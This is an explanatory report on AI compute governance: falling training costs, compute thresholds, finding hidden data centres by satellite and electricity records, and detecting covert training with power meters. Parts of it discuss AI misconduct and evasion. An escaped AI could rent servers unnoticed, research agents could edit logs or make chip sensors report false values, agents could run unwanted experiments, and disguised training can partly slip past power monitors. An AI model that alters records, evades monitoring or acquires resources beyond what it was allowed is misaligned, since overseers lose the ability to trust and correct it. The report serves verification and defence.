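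Scher's figures don't have this problem because he compares recent models directly. The computing power needed to match an existing model really has been falling quickly. It is unclear how much of that fall comes from distillation, since developers often don't disclose it, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. A concealed project could distill openly available models, and an escaped system could distill itself, but neither could use distillation to overtake the model being distilled.

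### A facility that shrinks

A capability that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents a month to train today uses about 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would be needed to train it in a month at later dates, if each rate held. The lowest rate is the one Patel and Han measured in small runs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
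| 1.57 times | 6,400 | 4,100 | 1,600 |
| 3 times | 3,300 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, the project shrinks from an industrial building to roughly a shipping container in four years. If it falls tenfold each year, that takes two years. The last cell of the table shows a single chip, which is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. Even with the slower rate in their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues warned that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

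Better chips also reduce the electricity needed, though they don't change the table, which counts computing power rather than physical chips. If computing power per watt doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the 1,100 H100-equivalents needed after two years would draw about 0.55 MW instead of 1.1 MW, and the 120 needed after four years would draw 30 kW instead of 120 kW. The combined effect of better chips and the falling need for computing power would be to reduce the power draw by a factor of about 4.2 a year, but only for an operation that could get the new chips.

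Training for ten months instead of one reduces the number of chips needed by about as much as two years of progress, if the computing power needed falls threefold each year. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers are learning to train across slow connections, so the chips don't all have to be in one building.

All this concerns training, but a self-improving system must also run its AI researchers. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because that estimate is based on a few open models over a short period, he pools it with three training estimates and gets a factor of 2.5. His simulation results depend more on this rate than on all the other inputs combined.

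### Matching today's models or keeping up

A shrinking facility is enough to reproduce today's capabilities, but the compute needed to stay at the frontier has been growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If that trend and a threefold yearly efficiency gain both continued for two years, reproducing a 10^26 FLOP model would take about 10^25 FLOP, while training a new leading model would take 2.5 × 10^27, over 200 times as much. The growth is not perfectly steady. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

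Whether a dangerous self-improving system would need frontier compute depends partly on what makes it dangerous. Some harms require only a certain level of ability, however capable everyone else's systems are. Ho's example is that soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves. By contrast, a system that had to outwit defenders would be at a disadvantage if it were two years behind their AI.

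There is also disagreement about whether a small operation could keep improving once it had caught up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers without much compute may never recognise it. This supports the sceptics in the dispute over compute bottlenecks. But if the next gains come from data, a small operation might find many of them itself.

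The first system to reach a dangerous level will most likely appear at the frontier, on hardware that everyone knows about. The rate at which computing requirements fall then determines how soon others can follow. If the leader needed 100,000 H100-equivalents, a hidden project could match it with 10,000 after about two years if requirements fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after one year if they fell by a factor of 10. The hidden project would then need around 10 megawatts, below which detection by satellite becomes unreliable. An escaped system may not have to wait at all, because it is already trained and needs only enough chips to run.

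### Rules fixed at a number of FLOP

Several laws and proposals single out AI models by the compute used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training budgets grow, because more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Training also becomes more efficient, so models can reach the same capabilities with less compute and fall below the threshold. Regulators who raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable exempt more of these equally capable models.

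An outright cap faces only the second problem, but in a severe form. Scher and coauthors have also proposed an international agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under that cap in about two years if the computing power needed falls 3-fold a year, in one year if it falls 10-fold, and in five if it falls 1.57-fold. The agreement is based on an assumed 3-fold yearly fall, so it would also restrict research into better algorithms. It would cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

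Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, the cap would hold for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. That is right for gains that come from designs like the Transformer. It is less reassuring about distillation, which works because someone has already trained a larger model. If a cap came into force after such models had spread, people could still use them to train good small models.

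### If AI speeds up the fall

The historical rates come from years in which people did nearly all the research. If AI doubled the pace of work on efficiency, a gain of 3 times a year would become 9 times, and the fall in computing power that takes four years in the table would take two. Improving data may be the easiest place to start. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are of a kind automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and testing the resulting models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow such a process but not stop it.

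Ho is more doubtful because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40%. A gain that large would reduce a training run of 10^26 FLOP to a month's work for a single H100, but only if the new methods also worked at that tiny scale. The Transformer results give reason to doubt that they would.

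Outsiders estimate efficiency from published models, so a regulator could set a threshold using last year's rate of improvement when a developer's internal methods already need much less computing power than that rate implies. A concealed project could get those methods only through publication, leaks or theft, but an escaped system that had helped develop them might already have them.

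## Can satellites and electricity data find a hidden data centre?

Satellite images usually reveal an undisguised 10-megawatt data centre, which can run about 10,000 of today's chips, but they are much less useful for finding smaller ones. Electricity records also cover smaller loads, but a data centre's load looks much like a factory's, and few people outside the utility see the records.

### What shows from above

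Nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat, so a 10 MW data centre produces about 10 MW of heat, day and night, and needs cooling equipment to carry it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats this equipment as one of three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. It appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. The other two features are rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation where power arrives from the grid.

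Data centre equipment doesn't look the same everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts can make out most of the equipment when each pixel covers 50 centimetres, but they generally need images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

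A data centre is easier to spot from space while it is being built than once it is running. Over many months, crews clear the ground, lay foundations, put up steel and add a roof. The clearing is visible even in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of ten metres a pixel. Once the site is finished, little about it visibly changes except the cars in the car park.

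Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that heat sensors would probably miss a working cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Its construction and repairs would be much easier to notice because they require specialised shipyards and vessels. They think a state would be more likely to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building, partly because its construction would attract little attention.

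### From cooling units to computing power

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with leads from news reports, company announcements, commercial databases and social media, rather than by scanning the landscape. They then look for the site in images and permits. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

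The next step is to count the cooling units. From the specifications of several hundred products, the researchers worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the electricity that the computers use. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the peak power of the whole facility.

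At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the cooling-water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Most checks show less close agreement. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though they had tuned the model partly on those same figures. They expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

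Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need one for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity. Epoch AI had six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on different evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

To estimate compute from power, the researchers divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the other equipment need. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying when the building opened, and the type greatly affects the estimate. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Compute would reach four and a half times its current level while power rose by two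 thirds, so someone tracking only electricity would miss most of the growth.

Epoch AI's catalogue lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The other 54% shouldn't be read as hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly covers the United States, and with few exceptions leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 MW are missing because nobody has looked into them. The 46% also doesn't measure success against concealment, because the owners of these sites applied for permits and often issued press releases, both of which a concealed project would try to avoid.

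### How small a site can escape notice?

The most direct evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every tested facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection floor could be anywhere in that range. A hit rate can only be measured on sites that someone has already found, and a deliberately hidden data centre might look different. A search across millions of buildings would also depend on the program's false-alarm rate, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. They acknowledge that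 their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Cooling equipment is another reason to expect a change near 10 MW, because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore have them, and they would look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Still, 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, so an analyst would also have to consider the size and arrangement of the towers.

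Some large facilities lack this clue. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now it shows that not every facility above 10 MW stands out.

The Federation of American Scientists is also less optimistic than the classifier's results suggest. It considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and says automated detection is still mostly an idea. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $140 million. A major government could pay that or use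 its own satellites, but a research group would need a tip about where to look.

The table summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten conclude for four sizes of facility. The last column gives other electricity users with a similar load.

| H100-equivalents | Not disguised | Actively concealed | Similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | Large crypto mines, smelters |
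| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Possible to hide | 335 to 1,325 data centres of this size or larger worldwide, plus factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Little disguise needed | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | Little disguise needed | Millions of mid-size commercial customers |

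Aircraft and drones capture more detail than satellites, which helps somewhat with data centres of around 1,000 H100-equivalents, but a state can close its airspace to them. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even when the machinery is underground, but they have to be close to the site. They can therefore confirm a suspicion but are of little use in a search.

A project can also divide its chips between several buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide all 20, so they recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards. Their argument depends on training working well enough across distant sites, which they expected but had not established.

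A 10 MW floor also allows more computing power to stay hidden each year as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years, if its owner could get the new chips.

### What the electricity system records

A utility knows the name, address and connection capacity of each large customer, and typically records its consumption every 15 minutes to an hour. Grid operators follow the flow through power lines and substations in near real time, but they often can't see individual customers. Regulators generally receive summaries, many of them annual.

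Almost nobody else sees data on individual sites. The Institute for Energy Research, citing Wired, notes that companies treat most details of their data centres' energy use as proprietary. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a study of what power readings reveal about the type of work, relied on synthetic data because owners don't share measurements of whole facilities. Even the national total had to be estimated in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), using equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Information is Power* (2026) that such gaps force grid operators into conservative and costly planning, and calls for mandatory reporting.

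The United States has begun to collect more data on data centres' energy use. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies to take part. On 27 November it proposed an annual national survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the survey would start that year.

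Other rules concern larger loads. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says that US federal regulators have approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. The requirement covers PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids has proposed rules for computing facilities of the same size that connect at high voltage. On 1 December Congress passed an act requiring the energy agency to add computing sites to its annual report on the power industry.

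These measures are meant for planning and reliability, and they would be poor at detecting hidden data centres. The 50 MW register would miss a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 40,000. The survey covers much smaller sites but relies on operators to fill in a form, which someone running a secret facility might not do. Because the form is annual, it could also add a year or more to the detection lag. The survey would be most useful as a list of legitimate sites. If analysts found an unlisted building that looked like a data centre, they would have a reason to visit it. This helps a government only within its own territory, unless other countries share their registers.

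### A flat 10 MW load

A data centre's electricity use stays high around the clock, while an office building uses much less at night. A utility that looked for large, steady loads would therefore find data centres, but also many other customers.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to a data centre. The energy agency has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, and some reach 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, as do large hospitals and universities to some extent. A 10 MW site would not stand out among other data centres either. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 large American sites with a median capacity of 36 MW.

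Ordinary developers hide their plans from competitors and neighbours, so secrecy is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta, which used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Unlike for power plants, there is no public list of proposed data centres to compare against.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with images. A building is suspicious if it looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW, or if it has a small grid connection but a lot of cooling equipment. Using both sources narrows the list of possible sites more than using either alone, but only if the same people can see both. A foreign intelligence service would usually have the images but would need to steal the meter readings.

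If a data centre generates all its own power on site, the utility has no load to record and receives no request for a connection. On-site generation is becoming normal among developers who don't want to wait for the grid, so it wouldn't attract suspicion by itself. Gas turbines do leave other traces, because they need fuel, have exhaust stacks that are visible from above, and require an air-quality permit in the United States. A state could avoid some of these traces by using a small reactor. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and consider it feasible, though far from trivial, for a government to generate that much power in secret.

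### Checking what companies claim

Satellite images are more useful when analysts already know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists compared them with company statements at two sites. The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations should have been, and the visible steelwork was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would be complete in December 2026.

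An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, already shows two fenced construction yards at the site, but nothing that indicates a data centre. The yards are near a power station and a housing development, and an analyst at the time would have had no particular reason to choose one explanation for them over another. The image became informative only after the company had said what it was building.

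The second site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and an image from October shows 12. Someone had commissioned a flight specifically to take the aerial photographs, and the site was already the subject of a local dispute.

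Ordinary images reveal little about whether a finished building is running, but thermal images can. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The published examples so far come from sites that were already known. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image, with 3.5-metre resolution, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says it shows which chillers and transformers are working and which parts of the site are dormant. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight over a new 50 MW data centre whose reported start date had passed. Cooling units covered the roof but were all cold, so the building was not yet in operation.

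Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and neither example involves a search for an unknown site. The examples show that thermal images can correct a wrong start date, which helps establish how long a project has been running. SatVu's example also shows that thermal images may not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data centre, because the same kind of equipment gives off heat at both.

### Whose chips, and what for

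Once analysts have found a building and estimated its power, they must still establish whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to computing other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but satellite images alone are unlikely to distinguish AI from other computing. Chip ownership records may help.

Even when a data centre's owner is known, it may be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI's entry for the Omaha site names Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as their user, but marks the user as speculative. Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Amazon, Oracle and others, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Epoch AI therefore often can't tell how much of a site a company uses, let alone what the company runs there.

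For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) treats images mainly as a source of leads for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses satellite images to check what states declare and to plan its visits. This approach requires an agreement that lets inspectors in. Without one, a suspicious image may never be checked on the ground.

### Where these methods help

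Satellites and electricity records are most useful against a concealed project that constructs a new building of 10 MW or more. Large data centres generally take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst who noticed the construction and recognised its purpose could raise the alarm before the chips were running. This method gives less warning if the project moves into an existing factory, and none if it uses a data centre that is already publicly known.

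If the AI acquires resources inside its own developer, there is no hidden building to find. Images can show that a developer is expanding faster than it has said, as images of the turbines in Memphis did, but they can't show what the expansion is for.

An escaped system that rents ordinary servers does not build anything, because it uses chips already in a provider's data centre. Those chips draw power regardless of who rents them. Even if they had all been idle, 100 H100-equivalents would add only about 0.1 MW. A typical large site has a capacity of 36 MW, and its load can vary by far more than 0.1 MW on an ordinary day.

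## Can anyone tell what a known data centre is computing?

The developer can usually tell what a data centre is computing, because its own software assigns the jobs to the chips. Outsiders would learn much less. With a fast enough power meter, they could probably recognise a large training run at a site that had promised not to train. They could not accurately measure how much work the site had done, or use power readings to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary AI research.

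### What a developer's records show

At a large AI company, a job scheduler, the program that allocates chips, logs who requested each job, how many chips it received and for how long. Usage accounts charge that time to a team or project. Network logs list which machines exchanged data, including machines outside the company. Finance staff compare spending with budgets.

Staff can check these records against one another. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours each day. If recorded jobs and known idle time add up to only 99% of that, 24,000 chip-hours are unexplained, as much as 1,000 chips use in a full day. The gap might come from crashed jobs or faulty chips, so a company that wants to find small unauthorised jobs first needs to know accurately how many chip-hours it normally loses to such problems.

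This kind of check finds chips running jobs that nobody recorded, but not recorded jobs that do something other than what their descriptions say. If an agent with permission to run experiments ran some that nobody wanted, the totals would still balance, and someone would have to read the code or the agent's messages to notice. Tracing responsibility also gets harder when agents start other agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. At its fourth step, Claude starts most agents, and people supervise hundreds or thousands of them "by exception". Jobs would then often have been requested by another agent. In July 2026 Cherny placed Anthropic at step three and moving towards four.

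Little is publicly known about how companies do this accounting. According to the same paper, Anthropic has published measurements of the resources its research uses and of its ability to oversee agents and intervene. OpenAI has reported how its researchers use coding agents, how often the agents succeed and how often people must step in. Neither company has proposed a threshold for any of these figures at which it would limit the agents. According to the paper, laboratories' existing rules also don't let a project use large amounts of compute without tracking what it works with. That is plausible, but the paper cites no evidence, and a small project might use less compute than a laboratory considers large.

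*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how they divide their compute between uses, what their agents have permission to do, and each known attempt by an AI to subvert research, including how it was discovered. The compute records could reveal a shift from experiments towards running AI systems that do research. However, companies would have to build systems to classify their compute use, and the record of subversion attempts would leave out any that nobody noticed. The paper suggests that governments collect these figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a sudden change at one company.

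### Records that the system can alter

A log is weak evidence about a system that could have changed it. Agents that do research often need broad permissions to install software, start jobs and repair broken tools, and an agent with enough control over a machine can edit the records kept there. *Comprehension Audits* lists circumvention of system controls among the misbehaviour that researchers have already documented. Immediately copying each entry to a machine that agents can't access protects it against later changes, but doesn't correct an entry that was false when it was written.

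The chips' built-in sensors have the same weakness. Nvidia's chips report their power use, temperature and other values through software on the computer that houses them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which such readings identified training with about 98% accuracy. Detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp consider it a more serious problem that whoever controls the software can make it report false values, which no improvement in analysis can correct. They are concerned with a company deceiving a regulator, but an AI system that gained control of its developer's machines could deceive the developer in the same way.

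One remedy is to build trustworthy logging into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that this would give the fullest view of what chips do but poses unsolved security problems and might require replacing existing chips. Another remedy is to attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing hardware, while the strongest would need new equipment around the chips. A third is to measure electricity use with an instrument that neither the company nor its AI controls. Researchers have tested this approach most concretely, first on single chips and then in simulations of whole buildings.

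### What one chip's current reveals

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 openly available AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

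Training is recognisable because each step has three phases. The chip runs the model on some data, calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then updates them. Inference has only the first phase. Memory speed probably limits the update more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip's current shows a short, distinctive dip.

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised the last figure to at least 98%.

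Other signals are less dependable or less developed. People have suggested that training uses higher-precision numbers than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers. Repeated changes to a model's weights in memory would be more direct evidence of training, but the same report estimated that a way to monitor them could take up to three years to develop.

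A detector that learns from examples of AI training may miss training disguised in a way those examples don't include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work on an H200 GPU and had a monitor raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training inserted into permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

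Three seconds is a very short detection lag, but that false-alarm rate would be unworkable across a large site. Monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the estimate is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could wait for alarms from many chips at once, but nobody yet knows how well that would work, because Kimpson tested one chip running one small model.

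The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the monitor normally raises the alarm whenever that task runs, and inspectors soon realise something is wrong. If the recording includes forbidden work, the monitor may fail to detect real training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor on known training work. They should also record on several days, since a monitor using a recording from a single session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

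Such a monitor would be hard to use in a research laboratory. A service that answers customers' questions does much the same thing every day, whereas researchers constantly run new programs. Inspectors would have to record each new kind of experiment in advance or accept frequent alarms. An alarm would also mean only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake.

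### The rhythm of a training run

Putting one meter on the power supply of a whole building would be much simpler. In a large training run, thousands of chips process their shares of the data at the same time, then exchange results before the next step begins. They draw about 30% less power during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at that rate. In inference, requests start and finish at different times, so the chips usually have no common rhythm.

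In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham tested whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. The rhythm varies because every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A simpler test that expected a constant frequency found 98% of steady runs, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Their method, which comes from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping stretches, finds the strongest frequencies in each, and looks for one that shifts only gradually from stretch to stretch.

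In simulations, the new method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Utilities' existing readings are far too infrequent to show the rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would still mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. The researchers therefore also ran a test that combined a whole day's evidence, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day, on the most effective disguise they had tried. At its strongest, the disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the longer test detected 44% of such runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected by this test however long it continued.

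In small experiments, training a model to the same quality with this disguise took 93% more compute. Another version took 267% more, and the longer test caught every run that used it within six hours. On a fixed set of chips, 93% more compute would stretch a one-month training run to nearly two months. That delay would seriously handicap a developer racing its rivals, but a patient government might accept it.

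These percentages come from simulated power readings, so they are less certain than they look. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulation of inference and have not compared it with real data. They measured the extra compute on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Other equipment and tasks can also draw power in a rhythm that resembles training. In a separate test, three classifiers examined five kinds of load that were not real training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and the oscillation of a power controller. Each classifier mistook every kind for training at least 97% of the time. Inspectors would have to learn a site's harmless rhythms before they could trust an alarm.

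They would also need permission to install the meter, which in another country means the host state's agreement.

### How much work could a power reading miss?

Some rules would limit the amount of computing instead of forbidding training, and enforcing them requires a count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a site could do without using more electricity than its declared work could explain. They assume a perfect meter and that the declared work really took place. The energy used then allows hidden work of up to

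*b = h(r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead term*

Here *b* is the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity over the same period, and *h* is the fraction of capacity that the declared work uses. The terms *r_high* and *r_low* are the most and least energy that one declared operation might plausibly need, and *r_hidden* is the least that a hidden operation might need. The overhead term covers uncertainty about electricity not used for computing, such as the power an idle chip draws.

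Suppose a machine can do 100 operations and its operator declares 50, so *h* is 0.5. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and each hidden one uses 0.8. The inspector must accept a reading of up to 70 units, because the declared work could have used that much. If it used only 50, the other 20 units could power 25 hidden operations, a quarter of the machine's capacity, even before the overhead term is included.

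Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the example, half the machine's time is free, so energy is the tighter limit. If the declared work used the full capacity, no hidden work could run, however uncertain the energy figures were.

To find realistic values, Kimpson and colleagues measured the Nvidia A100, an older chip. The energy per operation varied 25-fold, mostly because of the number format, and still varied twofold when the inspector knew the format. For an inspector who knows the format, the bound was 1.16 in the worst case, when declared work uses 42% of capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses adds about 0.90 to the bound, and overhead adds the other 0.26. The bound can exceed 1 because capacity is defined for the declared number format, and the chip can process some other formats faster.

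The figure of 1.16 deliberately assumes that every uncertainty works out in the hider's favour at once. The researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and the hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity. The worst case for an inspector who knows only the energy used and the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further checks reduce the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

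| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two real AI tasks that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

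The low figures depend on conditions that are hard to meet. No existing method lets an outside inspector reliably establish the chip's speed, and without a reliable figure for that speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what the hidden work is, and the inspector can't check that assumption.

Even 0.059 of a large site's computing is a lot. If the figure carried over from one chip to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the work that couldn't be ruled out would equal the full output of 5,900 of them. A separate building housing that many chips would draw about 6 megawatts. The demonstrated figure of 0.41 would correspond to 41,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their bound to many chips, so these conversions only indicate the scale.

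### Recognising work is easier than counting it

One paper finds that a power meter can detect most hidden training, and the other that it constrains hidden computing only weakly. The results are compatible because they use different information from the meter. The first relies on the timing of rises and falls in power, which is visible whether each operation uses much energy or little. The second estimates the number of operations from total energy, which is difficult because the energy used per operation is uncertain.

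This makes a power meter most useful at a site where all large training is forbidden, because recognising one run is enough to establish a violation. If a site may train up to some limit, inspectors must also work out which run a rhythm comes from and how large that run is. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that this requires the weaker energy measurement. A frontier developer's main research site is harder still, because training is routine there and detecting a run would not indicate anything unusual.

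### Would self-improvement have this rhythm?

If AI researchers discover a better training method, someone eventually has to train a large model with it, and a conventional training run keeps thousands of chips working in step. In simulations, the detection method found every undisguised run, even when the run used only a fifth of the power going to AI work. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would be a run on about 20,000. The simulations did not test smaller shares. The method's developers designed it for runs whose chips work in step. In their separate test of classifiers, the classifiers recognised a run without this synchronisation in 47 to 100% of cases.

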